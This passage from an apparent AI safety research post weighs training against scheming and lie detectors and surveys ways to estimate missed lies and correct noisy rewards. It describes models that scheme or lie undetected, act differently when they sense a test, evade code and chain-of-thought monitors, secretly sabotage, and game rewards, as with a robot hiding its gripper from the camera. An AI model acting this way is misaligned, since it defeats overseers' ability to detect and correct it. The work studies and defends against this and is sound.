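At R = 1, for example, the total share of schemers falls from 70% to 25%. This is an improvement only if detectable schemers are dangerous enough. If a detectable schemer does a fraction *d* of the harm of an undetectable one, the expected harm goes from 0.1 + 0.6*d* to 0.25, so training helps when *d* is above one quarter. A developer who can monitor the model closely, or decline to release it, has reason to put *d* below one quarter. The post gives the opposite case of a developer who is about to hand everything over to the AI,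 where even a detectable schemer could be catastrophic.

The post also suggests reasons not to train even if R is high enough. Detectable schemers could demonstrate the risk, or help researchers estimate how common undetectable scheming is.

### Discarding a model instead of correcting it

The case where R = 1 describes a developer who throws away every model that the monitor catches and starts again. Continuing to train a caught model may give a worse result. MacDermott gives an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If the developer discards failures and retrains until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test, and misaligned models can learn to pass with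 a small change, the chance probably stays at 10%. This second outcome is like the bottom row of the table, where every detectable schemer becomes undetectable.

In this example, 18% of the models would pass, so the developer would need between five and six runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that the runs probably wouldn't be independent. The same people think of all the training methods, so one failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

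The reply's main argument uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and discarding models that fail the test multiplies them by 9, giving even odds. Training on the test may reduce that factor to 1, which would make the test useless, but it may also improve the starting odds. If more than half of the trained models were aligned, training on the test would work better than discarding the models that fail it. According to the reply, this is most plausible early on, before a model's values have settled and while it is still too weak to fake the test.

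### What makes R large or small

The two-kinds example has its own version of R, with truthful responses in place of aligned models and hard-to-check lies in place of undetectable schemers. According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, it is

$$R = e^{(r_{\text{truth}} - r_{\text{hard}})/\beta}$$

Training on caught lies generalises to honesty when the reward model also penalises the lies that the detector missed. With β = 1 and SOLiD's rewards, a hard-to-check lie gets a reward of 1.85 and R is 0.43, so training favours the lie. Under pass-as-honest labelling, a lie that the detector never catches gets the same reward as the truth, so R is exactly 1. But if the reward model can't distinguish hard-to-check lies from other lies and gives both the average reward of −0.31, R is 3.7, and hard-to-check lies fall from 2% of responses to 0.6%.

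There are good reasons to expect that penalizing detected lies will not reduce undetected ones. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes joint work with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, warns that trying to train scheming out of a model may teach it to scheme more carefully. From the outside, a model that schemes more carefully looks the same as one that has stopped scheming. Hobbhahn's *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) points out that "be honest" and "be honest when this looks like a test" can both do well in training and on later tests, but only the first would carry over to ordinary use. Hobbhahn also expects that if cheating is the best way to earn reward on a task, adding a penalty for lying will eventually produce a model that cheats in ways the penalty misses.

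OpenAI and Apollo trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, on tasks that the models could complete only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and report the conflict. They mixed in similar tasks that had an honest solution, so that refusing everything wouldn't work. They also trained the models to reason from a short set of principles against deception. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, covering many kinds of deception absent from training. The rate of covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

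Some of this improvement may come from the models recognising tests. After training, they stated more often in their reasoning that someone was testing their honesty or alignment, in about 5% of cases. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when the researchers removed such statements and let the model continue, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted them into other reasoning. Hobbhahn thinks test awareness very probably can't explain the whole improvement. The count of covert actions included only cases where the written reasoning made the deception unambiguous, so it could miss other deception. In conversations that resemble ordinary use, deception, including false claims to have finished a task, fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

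*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a tentative case for training on detected misbehaviour. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.) The post argues that developers already train models to satisfy imperfect judges, mostly with good results, and that several different detectors are harder to evade together than one. In an Anthropic experiment it cites, researchers rewarded a model for hiding flaws in code from monitors. The model could use its reasoning to get past a monitor that read only the finished code, or one that also read the reasoning, but it couldn't improve against both at once. The post also favours drawing a general principle from each caught case and training on that, because penalising individual cases seems more likely to teach concealment.

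These results make it plausible that R can exceed 1 when training is varied enough, but none of them shows that R reaches a threshold as high as 3.

### What evidence would bear on R

R is hard to estimate because it requires counting models that, by definition, the monitor can't catch. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* suggests building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some of them and testing with the others. If the held-out monitors found less scheming after training, that would be evidence of real improvement, though it wouldn't guarantee the same result in untested situations.

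A commenter on the post doubts that researchers can find enough unrelated monitors today. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that supports this doubt, in which the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth about two independent votes. The commenter also objects that training against a monitor ruins it as a measurement tool, and that companies have an incentive to declare success. The author replies that training on caught examples can still be reasonable for failures that are common and individually minor, because continuing to observe them has little benefit.

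Researchers can also start with a model whose hidden goal they already know. Hobbhahn describes training o4-mini to secretly sabotage a rival model and then applying the same training against scheming. The model became much less likely to attempt sabotage, and its remaining attempts tended to be open, though the researchers still found some secret sabotage. This is fairly direct evidence about whether training reforms a schemer, but nobody had taught the model to resist the training, which a capable schemer might do.

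R also describes the range of models that a training process could produce, so one successful run can't establish it. Researchers would need to repeat the whole process many times, with and without the training, and examine each model using methods that weren't used in the training.

The corresponding ratio for lies is easier to measure. A trusted labeller can check random samples of responses from before and after training, and measure how the number of truthful responses has changed relative to the number of missed lies. This works as long as the labeller can recognise the lies and the model doesn't behave differently when there are signs of a check.

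## Estimating how many lies were missed

The same number of caught lies could result from many lies and a low detection rate or from fewer lies and a higher one, so a developer needs other information to estimate how many were missed. The most direct way to get it is to check some of the responses that the detector passed. Medical researchers have long done this to evaluate screening tests, which present the same problem.

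### Verification bias in medicine

Screening tests are usually cheap, while the definitive test may be expensive or invasive, so doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. Most of the illnesses the screening test missed therefore never enter the records, which makes its *sensitivity*, the medical name for the detection rate, look too high. In 1983 Begg and Greenes called this *verification bias* and showed how to correct it.

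*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The screening test flags 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors follow up every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, so they find all 80 illnesses the test caught but only 2 of the 20 it missed. Among the people they check, the test's sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) when it is really 80%. The false alarm rate appears to be 53% when it is really 10%, because the doctors check so few of the healthy people who tested negative. If they followed up only the positive results, the test would seem to catch every illness.

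The share of flagged people who are ill comes out correctly, at 47%, because it depends only on people with positive results. Begg and Greenes's correction builds on this. It estimates the share of illnesses separately among positive and negative results, then weights each share by how common that result is. For lies, the formula is

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{P(\text{lie}\mid\text{flagged})\,P(\text{flagged})}{P(\text{lie}\mid\text{flagged})\,P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{lie}\mid\text{passed})\,P(\text{passed})}$$

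In Alonzo's example, each of the two missed illnesses that the doctors found stands for ten, which gives 80 out of 100.

The correction assumes that the people doctors checked are typical of everyone with the same test result. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound scan of the heart. Only 78 of them also had the definitive test. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. But doctors may have chosen which patients to test further based on symptoms the study didn't record. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

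A developer who reviews a passed response only when a user complains has the same problem. Users are more likely to complain about lies they can recognise, so their complaints provide little evidence about the others. The mistake is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them.

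### A random audit

A developer can make the assumption true by choosing the passed responses at random. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, and a trusted labeller confirms that 800 of those are lies. The labeller then checks a random 1,000 of the responses that passed and finds 10 lies:

| | Responses | Checked | Lies found | Estimated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
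| Passed | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 810 | 1,790 |

At one lie per 100 passed responses, the detector missed about 990 lies and caught 800 of about 1,790, or 45%. Without the weighting, it would seem to have caught 800 of 810, or 99%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten lies. If the labeller finds 10 lies in 1,000 responses, the 95% range for the true share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which means 475 to 1,810 missed lies and a detection rate of 31% to 63%. Under SOLiD's rewards, lying earns more than honesty on average when the detection rate is below one third, so this audit can't quite rule out that training favours lying. An audit four times as large that found lies at the same rate would narrow the range for the detection rate to 37% to 53%.

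Comparing two audits takes even more work. If a second audit of 1,000 responses, later in training, found 5 lies instead of 10, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the rate of lies from 1% to 0.5%, the developer would need about 4,700 checks in each audit. Some corrections to the labels require estimating the detection rate separately for different kinds of response, which is even harder. If the 1,000 checks were split equally among ten kinds, a kind with no lies in its 100 checks could still have lies in 3% of its passed responses, three times the overall average.

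The labeller must also be very unlikely to mistake honest responses for lies. A labeller who did so 1% of the time would report about ten lies in this audit even if there were none. AI judges may fall well short of this standard. The one that Hollinsworth and colleagues used agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 50 responses. A second, more careful review of every alleged lie would remove most false accusations and take little work, because there are few alleged lies to review. It would not catch lies that the first review missed.

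### What finding no lies would establish

If the labeller found no lies in the 1,000 passed responses, the formula would give a detection rate of 100%. This is far more than the audit can support. When a share *q* of the passed responses are lies, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% only when *q* is above about 0.3%. The developer could therefore be 95% confident that the detector missed fewer than about 300 lies, and that it caught at least 73%. Establishing a higher detection rate takes many more checks:

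| Detection rate to establish | Passed responses to check, finding no lies |
|---|---|
| 73% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,300 |
| 95% | 6,700 |
| 99% | 28,000 |

These numbers assume 800 caught lies. If training had cut that to 80, finding no lies in an audit of 1,000 passed responses would show only that the detection rate was at least 21%, because there could still be nearly 300 missed lies. Honesty training is supposed to reduce the number of caught lies, so an audit of a fixed size tells us less about the detection rate as training goes on.

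Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable the corrected figure is when few misses are known. In their hypothetical study of 500 patients, doctors investigate 40 of the 400 people with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if they find five cases of disease, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. A real study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases among its 435 participants. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

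They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients and found that the choice of which patients to check matters a great deal. When doctors checked 60% of patients but almost nobody with a low test score, the 95% confidence intervals for the test's AUC contained the true value only 67% of the time. When doctors checked only 10% of patients but spread the checks more evenly across the scores, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. A developer who spends the whole audit budget on responses just below the detector's threshold could similarly end up confident in a wrong estimate.

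### Planting known lies

A developer can get a more precise estimate for less money by adding known lies to the data and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 450 of 500 planted lies, its detection rate on them is 90%, with a 95% range of 87% to 93%. If natural lies were equally easy to catch, the detector would have missed about 89 lies while catching the 800 in the audit example, but the audit estimated that it missed 990.

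The two methods would disagree like this if planted lies were easier to catch than spontaneous ones, and some evidence suggests they are. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe easily recognised instructed lies but missed most spontaneous ones, so a developer who tested it by planting instructed lies would have concluded that it caught nearly all lies.

Instructed lies can have obvious signs that natural ones lack. Hollinsworth and colleagues produced instructed lies by adding lines such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the prompt. One of the 8B model's deceptive replies, about a failing advertising campaign, begins with the stage direction "nervous smile" and later describes the assistant laughing nervously. The deceptive replies were also shorter on average than the truthful ones. For the 70B model, the averages were 242 and 291 tokens. A probe could therefore learn to recognise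 acting or short replies instead of lying.

Training a model to lie, instead of instructing it to, may not solve this. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn that such training may confine the behaviour to a small part of the network, which makes it easy to detect for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models.

Planted lies are still useful for finding a detector's weaknesses. If it misses most of the planted lies about whether the model ran some tests, for example, it probably misses many natural ones on the same subject. Catching most of the planted lies is weaker evidence that the detector works well on natural ones, because it shows only that the detector catches the kinds of lie someone thought to plant.

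### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, uses the overlap between the lies two detectors each caught to estimate how many both missed. An ecologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later catches a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose detector A catches 400 lies and detector B catches 300, with 200 in common. B caught half of the lies that A caught. If B also catches half of all lies, its 300 are half the total, so there are 600. In general,

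$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{400 \times 300}{200} = 600$$

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers each detector caught and *n*_AB is the number they both caught. Together the detectors found 500 different lies, so the estimate implies that both missed 100. It also gives detection rates of 67% for A, 50% for B and 83% for the two combined. The only labelling needed is to confirm that the flagged responses are lies.

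The method assumes that B is equally likely to catch a lie whether or not A catches it. If there are lies that neither detector can catch, the estimate is too low. For example, there might be 400 more such lies, all about work that nobody observed. The three counts and the estimate of 600 would stay the same, but the true total would be 1,000 and the combined detection rate would be 50%.

More generally, if B is *k* times as likely to catch a lie that A caught as it is to catch a lie overall, the true total is *k* times the estimate. In the example, a *k* of 1.5 would mean 900 lies. Chance variation alone gives a 95% range of only about 565 to 635, so a developer could report a narrow range that is far from the true total. The developer can't estimate *k* from the counts. A third detector would help to show whether particular pairs overlap too much, but not whether all three miss the same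 kinds of lies.

The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly catches lies that contradict the prompt and B mostly catches invented sources, they will have few catches in common. For lie detectors, an underestimate seems the greater risk, because detectors trained on similar examples probably miss similar lies, much as the nine AI judges mentioned earlier made many of the same errors.

A random audit avoids the problem. If a labeller checks responses drawn at random from the whole set, the chance of checking a lie doesn't depend on whether the detector caught it. The labeller then serves as detector B, and the share of lies found by the labeller that the detector had already flagged is an estimate of the detector's detection rate.

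### Does a detection rate carry over to new data?

A developer may rely on a detector's published performance instead of measuring it on the developer's own data. This is risky because detectors often do much worse on data unlike their training examples.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by training probes on one dataset and using them to flag lies in another. Some probes learned from the MASK benchmark, and others from TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy." The researchers applied the probes to DolusChat, set each threshold so that the probe caught 90% of the lies there, and measured how many honest responses it flagged. The last two columns below apply their results to 100,000 responses containing 1,790 lies, as in the audit example:

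| Model | Probe trained on | False alarm rate | Responses flagged | Flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 1,900 | 85% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 5,200 | 31% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 15,400 | 10% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 3,500 | 46% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 43,800 to 67,400 | 2% to 4% |

With the Qwen probes trained on MASK, the trusted labeller would have to review about half of all responses, too many for the detector to be useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried adding a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and the answer "Yes" before reading the activations. This greatly improved the Llama probe trained on TrueFalseFacts but made the Qwen probes somewhat worse.

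A developer who borrows a probe from elsewhere may not have the labelled DolusChat lies needed to set a threshold that catches 90% of them. If the developer keeps the original threshold, the detection rate may change as well as the false alarm rate. A surge in false alarms is easy to notice, because most flagged responses turn out to be honest. But the developer could mistake a fall in detection for a model that lies less, because both produce fewer flags.

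The source of the text matters too, even when the task stays the same. DolusChat's responses are short and come from commercial models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on these responses and applied it to text that the 8B Llama model had written, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high detection rates. For the 70B model, a probe trained on the model's own text did almost as badly on DolusChat's prewritten responses. Training and testing the probe on text from the same source kept false alarms low for the 70B model at detection rates up to 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a developer who trains a model on its own responses should train the detector on them as well.

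Even that may not be enough when the model tells a new kind of lie. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled responses from open models in 12 settings. The lies included denying an ability the model had, agreeing with a user's mistake and giving a false account of its own reasoning. They then trained Gemma models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds, the AUC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the untrained model's.

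That difference in AUC can mean a much larger difference in the share of lies caught. If the scores for lies and honest responses followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch 50% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, while one with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 would catch only 6% to 9%.

Hopkins and colleagues found that how well lie detectors transferred depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on models pretending to be bad at one task could recognise models pretending to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie mostly couldn't. Training on several kinds of lie didn't help with new ones. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the same settings with no special training, when asked whether there was a lie.

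Results on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, are also discouraging. Cooney and colleagues note that two common types of detector performed close to chance in many of its settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies in one of the benchmark's datasets, which uses questions about hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors transfer especially poorly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

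Casademunt and colleagues found a more hopeful result by studying lies that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often answer questions about these topics falsely but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers showed two of the models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The two models judged accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements did nearly as well as this self-check for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one.

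Casademunt and colleagues made the task easier by leaving out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed and by tuning the probes partly on ten questions of the same type as the test questions. The method also depended on the wording. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

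Because these results vary so much, a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured on one dataset will hold on another. The safest way to find the new dataset's rate is to audit a fresh random sample of it.

### Lies that the auditor can't recognise

Every estimate so far requires someone to recognise a lie on sight, or to have written it. In a random audit, a lie that fools the labeller counts as an honest response. Suppose the labeller in the example recognises every lie that the detector caught, but only half of the lies that it missed. The true number of missed lies would then be about 1,980 instead of 990, and the detection rate would be 29% instead of 45%. If the labeller recognised only a tenth of the missed lies, the detection rate would be 7%. The audit results would be the same in all three cases, and a larger audit would reduce the random error but not this bias.

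Hopkins and colleagues had trouble labelling lies even in situations they had set up themselves. They first labelled responses automatically, for example by whether the model changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. In samples of about ten responses per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on every case of flattery but only 70% of the false accounts of reasoning.

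In those cases, the researchers put a star next to a wrong answer after showing the model examples in which the starred answer was right. The model chose the starred answer and justified it with an argument about the question, without mentioning the star. An auditor who saw only the justification would have no reason to doubt it. It isn't clear that the model was lying, because the part of the network that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer.

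Africa and Pfau (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*. They asked a model to infer the gender of a blog's author and selected 34 persuasive but wrong answers. A probe that read the model's activations before the model began reasoning identified the correct gender in 74% of these. This doesn't prove that the model believed the correct answer, since a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. But an auditor who reads only the answer can't tell such a lie from an honest mistake. Africa and Pfau point out that some dishonest model behaviour wouldn't look suspicious in a human, and that researchers don't generally know how to identify it from behaviour alone.

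Better records can help auditors count some of these lies. If a developer logs every command that a model runs, an auditor can check the model's claim that it tested some code. Without such a record, the auditor has to judge how convincing the response is, and training may change how convincing the model's responses are. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more likely to get past human evaluators, so if auditors find fewer lies after training, the model may have become more honest or just more persuasive.

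## Correcting labels and rewards with known detection rates

A developer who knows how likely the labelling process is to catch each lie can try to correct for the lies it misses. They can give caught lies more weight when training a classifier, adjust the rewards to allow for detection errors, or penalise caught lies more heavily. These methods work on average if the detection probabilities are right and no lie is too hard to catch.

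### Counting each caught lie several times

If the process detects a lie with probability *e*, each caught lie stands for 1/*e* lies, including 1/*e* − 1 that the process missed. In the two-kind example, the process had a 10% chance of catching each lie of kind A and a 90% chance for kind B, and it caught 60 of kind A and 180 of kind B. Dividing each count by its detection probability gives 60/0.1 = 600 and 180/0.9 = 200, which are the true totals.

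Statisticians call this *inverse-propensity weighting*. It usually requires every example to have some chance of getting a label, but Bekker and colleagues point out that honest responses have none. The missed lies also remain in the data as apparently honest responses. If the developer gave each caught lie of kind A a weight of ten and changed nothing else, the weighted data would contain 600 lies and 940 apparently honest responses. The classifier would then estimate a lie rate of 39% instead of 60%.

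Bekker and colleagues therefore enter each caught lie twice, once as a lie with weight 1/*e* and once as an honest response with the negative weight 1 − 1/*e*. Training then minimises

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{caught}}\left(\frac{1}{e(x)}\,\ell_1(x) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e(x)}\Big)\ell_0(x)\right) + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\ell_0(x)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of responses, ℓ₁(*x*) is the cost of the classifier's score if the response is a lie, and ℓ₀(*x*) is the cost if it is honest. At a detection probability of 10%, the weights are 10 and −9. The −9 cancels the nine missed lies that the unlabelled data counts as honest. Kind A then has 600 lies and 940 − 540 = 400 honest responses, and kind B has 200 and 800, so the classifier learns the correct rates.

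The same cancellation works for any *e*. The process catches a lie with probability *e*, in which case the lie contributes both weighted terms, and otherwise the lie contributes ℓ₀. On average, its contribution is

$$e\left[\frac{1}{e}\,\ell_1 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\ell_0\right] + (1-e)\,\ell_0 = \ell_1$$

which is what it would cost with a correct label.

Bekker and colleagues warn against using the classifier to estimate the chance that each unlabelled response is a missed lie and then training it on those estimates. A classifier that marked every response as a lie would get a perfect score, because its estimates would also treat every unlabelled response as a missed lie.

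### When the detection probability is wrong

The weights depend heavily on *e*. If the developer thinks the process catches 20% of kind A lies when it catches only 10%, the 60 caught lies imply 300 instead of 600. In general, the estimated number of lies is the true number multiplied by the true detection probability and divided by the assumed one:

| Assumed detection probability for kind A | Lies implied by 60 caught | Estimated lie rate |
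|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200 | 120% |
| 8% | 750 | 75% |
| 10% (correct) | 600 | 60% |
| 20% | 300 | 30% |
| 30% | 200 | 20% |

Kind B's true lie rate is 20%, so the classifier ranks kind A as more suspicious as long as the assumed probability is below 30%. A developer who needs only the ranking can therefore use a fairly rough estimate.

If the detection rate is estimated too low, at 5%, the weights imply more lies than there are responses, and the total weight on honest responses is −200. Training can then keep lowering the loss by giving honest responses worse and worse scores. Bekker and Davis describe a decision-tree method that avoids this by capping the estimated number of positives in each branch at the number of examples there. They also note that some software can't handle negative weights.

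Bekker and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts and hospital records, after hiding some of the positive labels. The researchers gave the method the features that affected the chance of a label, but it had to estimate the probabilities. It ranked examples significantly better than both a naive classifier and two methods that assume constant detection. The constant-detection methods sometimes did worse than the naive classifier, because they added the right number of positives in the wrong parts of the data. The labelling probabilities ranged from 20% to 80%, so no correct weight was above five. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works on positives that are much harder to find.

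### Positive-unlabeled risk estimators

With constant detection, the caught lies are a fair sample of all lies, and the developer needs only the overall share of lies, α. The average cost then has two parts:

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{caught}}[\ell_1] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{caught}}[\ell_0]\Big)$$

The first part is the loss from lies. The second is the loss from honest responses, which the developer can't measure directly because none of them has a label. The formula calculates it by taking the loss from treating every response as honest and subtracting the part that comes from lies. This is the *unbiased positive-unlabeled risk estimator*, where "unbiased" means that its average over many samples equals the true loss. When the chance of detection depends on a lie's features, Bekker and Davis multiply each caught lie's terms by *c*/*e*(*x*),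 where *c* is the overall detection rate.

The estimated loss from honest responses can be negative, even though the true loss never is. A large neural network can memorise the caught lies and score them so confidently that the subtracted term outweighs the rest. The *non-negative* estimator, which Kiryo and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets the estimated loss from honest responses to zero whenever it would be negative. This stops training from pushing the estimate further and further below zero, but it doesn't correct a wrong α.

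In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) used these estimators to train reward models for simulated robots. In one set of experiments, a classifier learned to tell an expert's demonstrations from a robot's attempts, and the robot earned reward when its attempts looked like the expert's. The usual method labels all the robot's attempts as failures. Once the robot starts to succeed, the classifier can separate the two groups only by memorising irrelevant details. Xu and Denil instead treated the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. With the non-negative estimator, a robot arm nearly matched the expert at lifting an object and did much better than the usual method at stacking blocks.

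They also used the estimator to find situations where a reward model was unreliable, and gave no reward in those situations. Without this safeguard, the arm learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model gave it a high score even after it had dropped the object. With it, the reward dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. The unbiased estimator did no better than the ordinary methods on the lifting task, so the non-negative version was needed.

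The labelled examples in this study were successes, or situations with reliable scores. In honesty training they would be lies, and the lies a detector catches are probably a less even sample than the demonstrations Xu and Denil chose. The result also depended on α. The classifier marked everything as a failure when α was too low and as a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil found a good value by trial and error, and used it throughout training even though the share of successes grew as the robot improved.

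### Correcting the reward for detection errors

A developer can also correct the rewards directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) do this for checkers that make random errors.

Under pass-as-honest labelling, suppose the intended reward is 1 for an honest response and 0 for a lie. The detector passes an honest response with probability 1 − *f* and a lie with probability 1 − *e*. The developer needs one reward for passed responses and another for flagged ones that give the intended values on average:

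$$(1-f)\,r_{\text{pass}} + f\,r_{\text{flag}} = 1, \qquad (1-e)\,r_{\text{pass}} + e\,r_{\text{flag}} = 0$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$r_{\text{pass}} = \frac{e}{e-f}, \qquad r_{\text{flag}} = -\frac{1-e}{e-f}$$

With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the *backward correction* gives a passed response a score of 1.013 and a flagged one −0.253. A lie then scores 0.2 × 1.013 − 0.8 × 0.253 = 0 on average, as intended.

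But the correction uses the average detection rate *e* for every lie. A lie that the detector catches with probability *e*ₖ gets an average corrected score of (*e* − *e*ₖ)/(*e* − *f*). If the detector catches it only 5% of the time, it scores 0.95, compared with 1 for the truth. Before the correction, the lie averaged 0.95 and the truth averaged 0.99, so the correction widens the gap only from 0.04 to 0.05.

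The correction has a limited effect because the detector only passes or flags a response, which gives the correction just two values to work with. It adds a constant to every reward and multiplies every gap between rewards by 1/(*e* − *f*), here about 1.27, so the order of the responses doesn't change. It does restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which detection errors upset by shrinking the gaps. Multiplying β by *e* − *f* instead would lead to the same best policy.

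Using separate detection rates for each kind of response can fix the problem in principle. If the detector catches 5% of hard-to-check lies and flags 1% of honest statements on the same subjects, a passed response of that kind should score 1.25 and a flagged one −23.75. These lies then score 0 on average, and the honest statements score 1. To use these values, the developer has to know each response's kind.

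### What the backward correction achieved

Ordinary GRPO would undo the correction, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, or divided by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors. They trained small models on school mathematics problems with a checker that made random errors. The last three columns give accuracy with Dr. GRPO:

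| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, but at the higher error rates the corrected models still did much worse than models trained without errors. In the third row, the corrected model beat the one trained without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also help the model generalise.

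They then used real reward models as the checkers and estimated the error rates on a fifth of the data. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

One of their comparisons suggests that gains of this size could partly be chance. They also tried the correction with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. By their own algebra, this should give the same training signal as no correction, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without the correction for one reward model and 0.8 points higher for the other. Although the algebra predicts no change, they take the drop as confirmation that the correction needs an adjusted standard deviation.

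El Mansouri and colleagues' method for estimating the error rates would also be risky for lies. They created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. This resembles planting known lies, and a checker may catch planted errors more easily than the model's own.

### The forward correction

The backward correction divides by *e* − *f*, so it gives very large rewards when the two rates are close. At a 60% detection rate and a 50% false alarm rate, a passed response scores 6 and a flagged one scores −4. Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* instead reweights the policy updates so that, on average, they point in the same direction as they would with error-free rewards. It requires only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which for a lie detector is the false alarm rate.

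A simple pair of weights shows why the detection rate isn't needed. Give passed responses a weight of *f* and flagged ones −(1 − *f*). The average weights are then

$$\text{truth: } (1-f)f - f(1-f) = 0, \qquad \text{lie: } (1-e)f - e(1-f) = -(e-f)$$

Honest responses have no effect on average, and training makes lies less likely as long as *e* is greater than *f*. The detection rate affects the strength of this effect but not its direction. Since these weights are the original rewards minus a constant, subtracting a group average would cancel the change. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers apply both the forward and the backward correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

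A false alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate, because a trusted labeller can find the false alarms among the flagged responses. Cai and colleagues estimate the equivalent rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward correction made learning faster and more stable when errors were frequent. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

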